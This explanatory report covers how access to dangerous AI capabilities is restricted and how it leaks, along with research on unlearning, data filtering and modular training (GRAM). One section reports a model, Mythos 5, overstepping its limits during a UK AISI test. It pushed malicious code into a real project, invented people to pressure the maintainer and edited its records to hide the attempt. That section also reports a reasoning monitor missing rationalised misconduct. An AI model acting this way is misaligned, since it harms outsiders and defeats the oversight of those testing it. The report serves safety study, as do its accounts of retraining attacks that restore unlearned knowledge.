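A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The article, published two weeks later, relied on one unnamed person and some documentation. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, so it is hard to doubt that they had access.

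Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment. It remains unclear whether anyone else got in the same way, or whether Anthropic had noticed anything before reporters asked.

The group says it did no damage. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reprints parts of the Bloomberg story, includes the source's claim that the members only wanted to play with new models. They reportedly avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites instead, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

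If that is true, the group stayed hidden by not using the capability that Anthropic was trying to restrict. A malicious user would have used it, and might still not have stood out much, since Glasswing's partners were supposed to be looking for software flaws. Anthropic's vetting of those partners made no difference, because the people in this group never applied.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, went further in an interview for *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), arguing that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. This is a guess, because the group's success is evidence that the access controls were weak, but not evidence about whether anyone else got past them.

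### Hacking tools that got away

Intelligence agencies were trying to limit hacking tools to a few trusted people long before AI companies were. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years.

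A month later, hackers whom the US and British governments linked to North Korea used EternalBlue in WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

Nobody has publicly established how the tools escaped. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, went to prison for taking home a huge number of secret files, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers.

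Peter Williams, the general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. Trenchant is a division of the American defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. Over three years, Williams had sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. He received about $1.3 million, and the US Justice Department put the company's losses at $35 million.

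Williams had reportedly worked for an Australian intelligence agency before joining Trenchant, and so had presumably passed much stricter checks than an AI company runs on its customers. According to court filings, when Trenchant learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the investigation.

An exploit is easier to steal than a hosted AI model, because it is a small piece of software that works for anyone who has it until someone fixes the flaw it uses. An insider at an approved firm can't sell a copy of Mythos, because the weights stay with Anthropic, but the insider can ask Mythos for exploits and sell those.

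### A cleared scientist

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, had sent them, acting alone. Ivins had a security clearance and a good reason to handle anthrax, and had helped the FBI analyse the spores early in the investigation.

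Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the case. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the scientific evidence in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's care, but that the science alone could not establish their origin. The committee did not review the rest of the FBI's case or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

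If the FBI was right, Bruce Ivins, a trusted army scientist with legitimate access to anthrax, carried out the 2001 attacks alone. Better vetting might have helped. A panel made up mostly of psychiatrists later found that his history of mental illness would have ruled out a clearance if the army had known about it. But an AI company could hardly demand psychiatric records from every biologist who wants a better model, and most people with such a history are not dangerous.

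### Copying the weights

Weight theft would be the worst of these failures for a hosted model, because none of the provider's controls would apply to the stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft, but people have leaked weights that a developer sent to them or their employers.

Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old model. Neither model was especially dangerous, but both cases are good evidence for keeping weights on the developer's servers, since users can't leak weights they never receive.

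Access can also escape through hackers and the developer's own staff. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had started to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Because the files are very large, the limit would make them slow to copy and give the company more chance to notice a theft. This seems sensible, though there is little public evidence about how well it would work against a capable intelligence service or an employee who knows the limits.

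### When the model does the harm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests dangerous capabilities, is about as trustworthy as a user can be. In July 2026 it ran a security exercise in which seven models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had turned off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers and left internet access on to measure what a capable attacker could do.

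AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of that model's 43 runs as affected.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

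Nobody had asked the model to do this, but AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone either. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because the model did the same in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, so a clear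 instruction helped a great deal but wasn't a reliable safeguard.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 this explained. Astra's figure is hard to interpret too, because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs.

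AISI points out that the models it tested were not commercially available in that configuration. But Glasswing partners also had Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity filters lifted, and a partner that connected it to the internet would have had a fairly similar setup. The filters protect against harmful actions by the model itself as well as misuse by the user, so lifting them for a trusted user removes both protections.

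A careless supplier can create the same danger without knowing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the open internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant records. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

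### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each organisation with access has a 1 percent chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* organisations is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39 percent for 50 organisations and about 87 percent for 200. Glasswing grew from roughly 50 organisations to roughly 200 between April and June.

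This calculation is crude because the 1 percent is invented and real holders differ. A bank with hundreds of users has more ways to leak than a firm with five. Lindner thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the first companies.

The chances aren't independent either, since many companies use the same contractors and software. If the only weak point were one supplier that all 200 companies relied on, the yearly chance of a leak would be just 1 percent, but a single failure could expose everyone's access. The formula also counts a hobbyist who builds websites the same as a spy who wants exploits.

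To keep the risk of a leak as low with 200 holders as it was with 50, each holder would have to be about four times less likely to leak. If a programme starts with large technology companies and later admits smaller ones that have less to spend on security, the average holder would probably become more likely to leak instead. However, more holders can fix more flaws, so a later leak may be less useful to an attacker.

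### What limits the damage

The best-supported safeguard against leaked hacking tools is to repair the flaws they exploit. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The National Audit Office found that every NHS organisation infected by WannaCry was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. This is a good argument for letting defenders use a new model first, provided people install the fixes. The argument is weaker in biology, because developing a vaccine and giving it to everybody takes far longer than updating software.

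Being able to withdraw access quickly also helps. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. Nobody could have withdrawn a published exploit this way. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, and the group with Mythos Preview had reportedly been using it for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story.

Monitoring a model's stated reasoning may not be enough to catch harmful behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model had rationalised its actions as acceptable. AISI was alerted by unusual data leaving its systems, which security staff could detect regardless of the model's reasoning.

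Limiting what a model can reach is the most dependable protection against harm by the model itself. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected", and the institute now requires its staff to justify any internet access. The same rule makes sense for customers. Anthropic already asks Red Team users to restrict outgoing connections, but penetration testers can't isolate the model completely because it has to reach the client's network.

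Insiders are harder to contain, as abuse of the access channels built for police also suggests. A provider can require two people to approve the most sensitive actions and have someone outside the team investigate leaks. There is less evidence for these measures than for patching, but an outside investigator would at least have kept Williams from running the inquiry at Trenchant.

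## Can a dangerous capability be removed from a trained model?

A stolen account or a leaked copy of the weights would matter much less if the model no longer had the dangerous capability. Unlearning is meant to remove the capability after training, at a small fraction of the cost of filtering the data and training again. It does well on the standard tests, but people who can retrain an unlearned model have usually been able to restore most of the capability quickly.

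### The basic method

The developer collects two sets of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible. The retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as ordinary encyclopedia articles. The developer then trains the model further, so that its error rises on the forget set and stays about the same on the retain set. Most methods look for the weights that minimise

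L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L(θ) for the total penalty. The penalty L_forget(θ) shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the penalty L_retain(θ) grows as the model gets worse on the retain set. The positive number λ sets how much the developer prioritizes the retain set.

In the simplest version, called gradient difference, L_forget is the negative of the model's prediction error on the forget set, so minimising it maximises the error. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that raising the error this way tends to damage unrelated knowledge too. If λ is too small, the model may become useless at everything else, and if λ is too large, the model stays useful but may forget very little.

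Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its answers. When the model processes text from the forget set, RMU pushes the activations towards a random direction, which usually turns the output into gibberish. The retain penalty keeps the activations on other text close to those of the original model.

### Hiding a capability and removing it

A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it in its weights but no longer use it when asked. A benchmark records only the answers, so the score would be the same in both cases.

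Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should give no clue to whether the right year is 1948 or 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

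This is a stricter standard than safety always requires, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Hiding a capability so well that nobody can get at it would also be enough. But testers can't easily know whether a capability is hidden that well, because they can't try every method an attacker might use.

### The WMDP benchmark

In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. The first version of the test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but not dangerous enough to keep secret.

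The first version of the paper used CUT, a predecessor of RMU. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9 to 24.9 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. Results on a larger model, Yi-34B, were similar, although its MMLU score fell by about four points.

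Li and colleagues argued that CUT did more than hide the knowledge. Simple tools that read the model's activations recovered little more of it than guessing would. An automated search for bypasses, tested on only two questions, succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but failed against the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours.

They also measured accuracy on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. It fell about as much as on the public questions, which is good evidence that the benchmark is a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge.

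Even on these results, unlearning did considerable damage. The model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage. They suggested giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as security professionals and virologists, which is a form of tiered access.

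### Two tests of whether the knowledge had gone

Deeb and Roger designed an elicitation test, which means further training on a little relevant data to see whether a supposedly removed capability returns. Such training may simply teach the model the material again, so they used facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. If the model did well on the rest, those facts must still have been in its weights.

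"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods, including gradient difference and RMU, mainly on the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. After unlearning, the researchers retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For facts the model had learned in its original training, it recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Most of the targeted facts came back even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

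The 88 percent figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent on four-choice questions, the unlearned model would have recovered to 88 percent of that, or 52.8 percent. Subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing leaves 27.8 of the original 35 points, so the model would still have recovered most of the knowledge, about 79 percent.

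By contrast, when the facts were invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly beforehand, the model recovered less than 35 percent of its accuracy for two of the three methods. Tests of unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore be too optimistic, since dangerous knowledge mostly comes from the original training. A bigger limitation is that the test covers facts and not skills. A skill such as programming would be hard to split into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

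*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU with another unlearning method, negative preference optimization (NPO), and with ordinary refusal training. The researchers applied each method to Zephyr-7B, then trained each resulting model further on ten examples that contained none of the dangerous material. The table gives the models' scores in percent. The original model scored 64.4 on the biology questions and 58.1 on MMLU.

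| Method | Biology score after treatment | Biology score after ten harmless examples | MMLU score after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 49.7 |

After training on ten harmless examples, the RMU model regained about 92 percent of the accuracy it had lost. Ten such examples can't teach a model advanced virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. Another technique restored the RMU model's score to 64.7 percent without changing its weights.

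Łucki and colleagues concluded that these methods mostly hide knowledge, as refusal training does, and that testing only a model's answers can make unlearning look successful when it isn't. NPO was the most robust method, but it damaged general knowledge more than RMU did. These results undermine the claim that the knowledge was gone, but they don't show that Li and colleagues' method failed on the hosted models it was designed for, whose users never see the weights.

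### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, offer some of the best evidence about why this happens. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and, for comparison, another model on English alone. To try to remove the bilingual model's Korean ability, they then trained it to imitate the English-only model until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

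When later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model did. But a new model, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So two models can behave almost identically while one of them still has a hidden capability. This suggests that changing a model's answers, even perfectly, isn't enough to remove the underlying capability.

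Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. They first unlearn the capability in the usual way. They then damage a copy of the unlearned model by mixing random noise into its weights:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

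N is a set of random numbers, β sets the size of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the unlearned model the noise replaces. The final step trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. The copy regains the useful abilities, because the unlearned model displays them, but not the dangerous capability, which the unlearned model may still contain but does not display. More damage makes the removal more robust, but the repair then takes more compute.

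At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much computing power and needing labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. But these results come from very small models trained on languages and arithmetic. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-weight Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made unlearning more robust but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation in that test. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger experiment.

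For a frontier model, 60 to 80 percent of the original training cost would be a huge expense. But developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little to the cost of the small one. The method is probably most practical when used this way.

### How robust unlearning is in 2026

More recent methods try to make the removal withstand retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes one that searches for weights at which the capability stays removed even after the most harmful small change to them. According to the survey, combining this method with NPO matched an earlier tamper-resistant method without its heavy computation. This is progress, but the earlier method is a fairly low standard, since Łucki and colleagues report that it stopped some kinds of retraining and had no effect on others.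 Lee and colleagues also found that the weight-searching method, used without NPO, deteriorated considerably under longer retraining.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), the broadest recent test of unlearning, examined several well-known methods, including some claimed to resist retraining. None of them prevented recovery once the testers had tried enough training settings. The testers retrained the models on most of the WMDP biology questions, so the models may have learned some of the material afresh. The test is therefore less clean than Deeb and Roger's as a test of whether the knowledge was only hidden, but an attacker wouldn't care where the knowledge came from. The test left out methods whose developers had not published a model.

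Researchers still don't fully understand why unlearned models recover so easily, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes a sturdier method. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that separating a capability during the original training works better than removing it afterward. For now, developers who publish an unlearned model's weights should expect a competent attacker to recover much of what they tried to remove.

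### Knowledge that comes back another way

Even a perfect method for removing specific facts might not remove a capability. Barez and colleagues point out that a capability often depends on many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless on their own. After knowledge of a particular exploit is removed, a model might still derive the exploit from basic programming concepts.

A model might rebuild a removed capability by reasoning from what it still knows, but this takes many correct steps, and the model may fail at any of them. Developers can also test whether an unlearned model can still complete a dangerous task, instead of only asking it for facts. Stronger models reason better, though, so the risk of rebuilding will probably grow as models improve.

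*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are different goals, and that neither guarantees the other. A developer can delete a particular scientific paper from the training data, but there is no single item to delete for a general idea such as how to make a toxic molecule. In the paper's example, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw something very like him, because the training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. This seems to show the difficulty of finding all the relevant data more than it shows that models can rebuild what they never saw. Both problems would matter when trying to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model.

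They also point out that people can put harmless-looking answers to harmful use, but that problem applies equally to refusals and filters.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model from which developers have removed the concept of a tiger but not the concepts of cats, size and stripes. A user who describes a tiger as a big, striped cat can then get the model to answer questions about tigers. Removing the concepts of cats and stripes as well would make the model worse at answering questions about house pets and zebras. They conclude that developers would need filters even if unlearning worked perfectly.

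This is a strong argument against relying on unlearning alone, but the user still has to find and supply the missing knowledge. An expert could do this easily, whereas a beginner might not know what was missing. A safety classifier could also detect dangerous material in the prompt. The protection would be weaker if the model could find the missing knowledge itself by searching the internet.

Unlearning can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect them, including in code it writes.

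### Hosted models

Unlearning is most useful when users can't retrain the model. The elicitation tests required access to the weights, and customers of a hosted model normally send only prompts. Łucki and colleagues cite a separate study in which prompts alone recovered moderate amounts of knowledge from an RMU model. They did better with text that raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.9 percent when added to a prompt. But they used the weights to find that text, and the model's answers were often wrong or incoherent even when its test score was high.

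Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider could run unlearning again to remove the dangerous material after a customer's fine-tuning and before putting the model into service. This seems workable, though the provider would have to do it for every customized model and check that it hadn't damaged the abilities the customer paid to add.

Unlearning could also help when a classifier misses a harmful request, because the model would have less dangerous knowledge to draw on. But the two safeguards may share weaknesses. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that appears when the model recognises a harmful context. If so, RMU works partly like a filter inside the model, and a well-disguised request might get past both RMU and the classifier.

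A provider that wants to keep the capability for trusted users also has to run two models. Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos by changing the filters, but a version of Fable that had unlearned the capability would need its own weights. A second model may be worth the expense in biology, where Wybitul estimated that fewer than 1% of queries concern pathogens, so most users would hardly notice the loss. It makes less sense in cybersecurity, because many programmers need a model that understands software flaws.

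## Can a model be trained so that a capability can be switched off?

Unlearning works badly because the model has stored the dangerous knowledge in its weights, where nobody can reliably find it. A developer can avoid this problem during training. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, but then no user gets the capability. A newer approach trains the model to keep the capability in a separate part, which the provider can leave out when it serves the public.

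### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They designed the filtering to keep models from learning the biology covered by the WMDP benchmark.

Their filter first searched the training documents for specialist terms, using a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the benchmark's subjects. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms and kept the rest, about 92 percent. A small classifier could then identify harmless documents among those flagged and restore them. Running this classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, presumably including a lot of harmless biology.

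The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the benchmark's biology questions, they did no better than chance when judging each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues added this format because the original multiple-choice test is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, well above chance, which is a good reason to be careful with any score on this benchmark, including the unlearning results.

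Filtering's main advantage over unlearning is that it is much harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, and the models still showed substantial resistance. They estimate that this is more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training can withstand. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back.

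The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing costs would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be getting good training material. The WMDP material was expensive to produce, and truly dangerous material may be even harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering protects well against amateurs, who wouldn't know what to collect, but much less well against a state laboratory that already has the documents.

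Filtering, like unlearning, doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations when it processes harmful text, made it much harder to get answers this way. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied a passage.

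This weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one filtered model and let it search a restricted library only when it is working for a trusted user. That would be a cheap way to offer tiered access, though it would probably work better for facts than for skills, since reading a virology paper doesn't give the reader a virologist's skills.

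*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found a smaller effect. The researchers used a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop in the model's other abilities. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, so the result is fairly weak evidence of how much a filter would remove from a stronger model.

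The study also shows how hard it is to decide what to remove. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier on artificial test documents. The most accurate was a large Claude model with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. When they used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without filtering. They suspect that the artificial documents did not represent real ones well. They left for future work the question of whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge.

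Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as the unwanted subject. With this filtering, models with 1.8 billion weights needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine. This is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than the ones tested.

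### Why not train a model for each group of users?

A provider could train an unfiltered model for trusted users and a filtered one for everybody else. This becomes expensive when users need different things. A virologist, for example, has no need for the hacking skills that a penetration tester uses. With four subjects to allow or withhold separately, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and each would require its own training run. The provider would also have to keep all 16 models running, including any that only a few people used.

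Branching avoids repeating most of the training. The developer trains one model on filtered data, then makes a copy for each sensitive subject and trains that copy further on the subject. However, the provider still has to run several models. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the need for separate models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared model behaves, so one model can serve everybody with different adapters attached. Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may be too small to learn a subject properly when there is a lot of material.

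### Gradient routing

When a model trains on a piece of text, an algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which is a signal for how to adjust that weight to reduce the model's error. Normally any text can change any weight, so knowledge of viruses ends up mixed with everything else. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. A mask value of 1 lets the signal through and a value of 0 blocks it, so the developer can choose which part of the model learns from a given text, and can delete that part after training.

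The method can also capture related material that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues directed a model's learning about the word "California" into a single number in its internal activations, and that number also became associated with Oregon, Sacramento and Los Angeles. They call this effect absorption. Once part of the model starts to specialise in a subject, it helps to predict similar text, so there is less pressure on the rest of the model to learn that subject.

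Researchers tested whether deletion works by training a small model on children's stories and trying to remove its ability to write about forests and trees. When they labelled every relevant story, filtering those stories out made the ability hardest to restore through retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. But gradient routing also made the model worse at writing other stories, and the more data they routed, the worse it got.

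A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, shows the same problem. Cloud and colleagues routed the learning from just 20 terms, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small region of the model and then deleted the region. At first this hurt the model's performance on ordinary text slightly more than on virology, so the region must have held a lot of general ability. After a brief repair, and retraining on two virology documents, the model's error remained 0.182 higher than before on virology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. So the method removed some knowledge specific to virology, but it also damaged the model's general ability.

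### GRAM: one model with removable modules

In July 2026 Roland and colleagues, a team that includes Cloud, published a version meant for access control. They call it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

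h_out = m₁·E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and m₁ is always 1. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code, in that order, a member of the public would get the switches (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and an approved virologist would get (1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

The developer has to label the training text by subject. General text trains the core, sometimes with a randomly chosen module active, so that the core learns to work with or without a module. Text about virology passes through both the core and the virology module. It always trains the module but trains the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).

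The core is allowed to learn from virology text because separating the two completely makes the model perform somewhat worse. In a test on children's stories, the model did worse on the subjects it was supposed to keep when the core never learned from the sensitive text. Letting the core always learn from that text improved performance on those subjects, but switching a module off then removed much less. The developer therefore has to choose how often the core learns from the sensitive text, somewhere between never and always.

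Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles from a single training run. Roland and colleagues did not report results for all 16. Their main test averages over five: the core alone and the core with each single module. They also tested the model with every module on, a combination not used in training, and it did as well on virology as with the virology module alone. LoRA adapters generally interfered with one another when more than one was active.

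### Measuring what is gone

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They first train a standard model on all the data and record its error on each subject as training goes on. For any other model, they then ask how much of that training the standard model needed to reach the same error. In symbols,

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

where M is the model under test, B is the standard model, D is the subject and ℓ is a model's final error. L(s) is the standard model's error after s training steps, and L⁻¹ reads that curve backwards, from an error to a number of steps. Suppose that the standard model trains for 100,000 steps. If another model predicts virology text only as well as the standard model did after 60,000 steps, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the user may have and 0 for the others.

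A model with a ratio of 0.6 may have lost much less than 40 percent of its ability, because error falls quickly early in training and slowly later on. If error fell in proportion to s^(−0.1), for example, a ratio of 0.6 would mean an error only about 5 percent higher. The ratio is useful for comparing methods, but we can't use it to judge whether the model's remaining ability would help someone build a weapon.

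### How well GRAM works

The first test used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues treated four topics, including alien encounters, as sensitive. They compared GRAM with filtering, with LoRA adapters, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The table gives average compute ratios, with the last column showing those for the removed topics after an elicitation test.

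| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to filtering's in every column. Retraining almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal, as the earlier work on unlearning would suggest. Even with filtering, the ratios for the removed topics stayed fairly high, probably because a story about aliens has a lot in common with other stories. In one example, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house. The model had him meet a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and find tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

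A more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. The general text came from educational websites, scientific papers and code. The four sensitive subjects, which together made up 1 percent of the training text, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce its five models, whereas GRAM used no more computing power than one run. MaxEnt reduced performance on the unwanted subjects, but retraining mostly reversed this.

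The retraining in this test used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in "Deep Ignorance". Roland and colleagues say that this represents an attacker with limited means, and that a better-equipped one should be able to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model. Such retraining is a concern mainly if outsiders obtain the model's weights.

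They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, each on an amount of data suited to its size. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed the unwanted subjects more thoroughly from larger models. A likely reason is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject.

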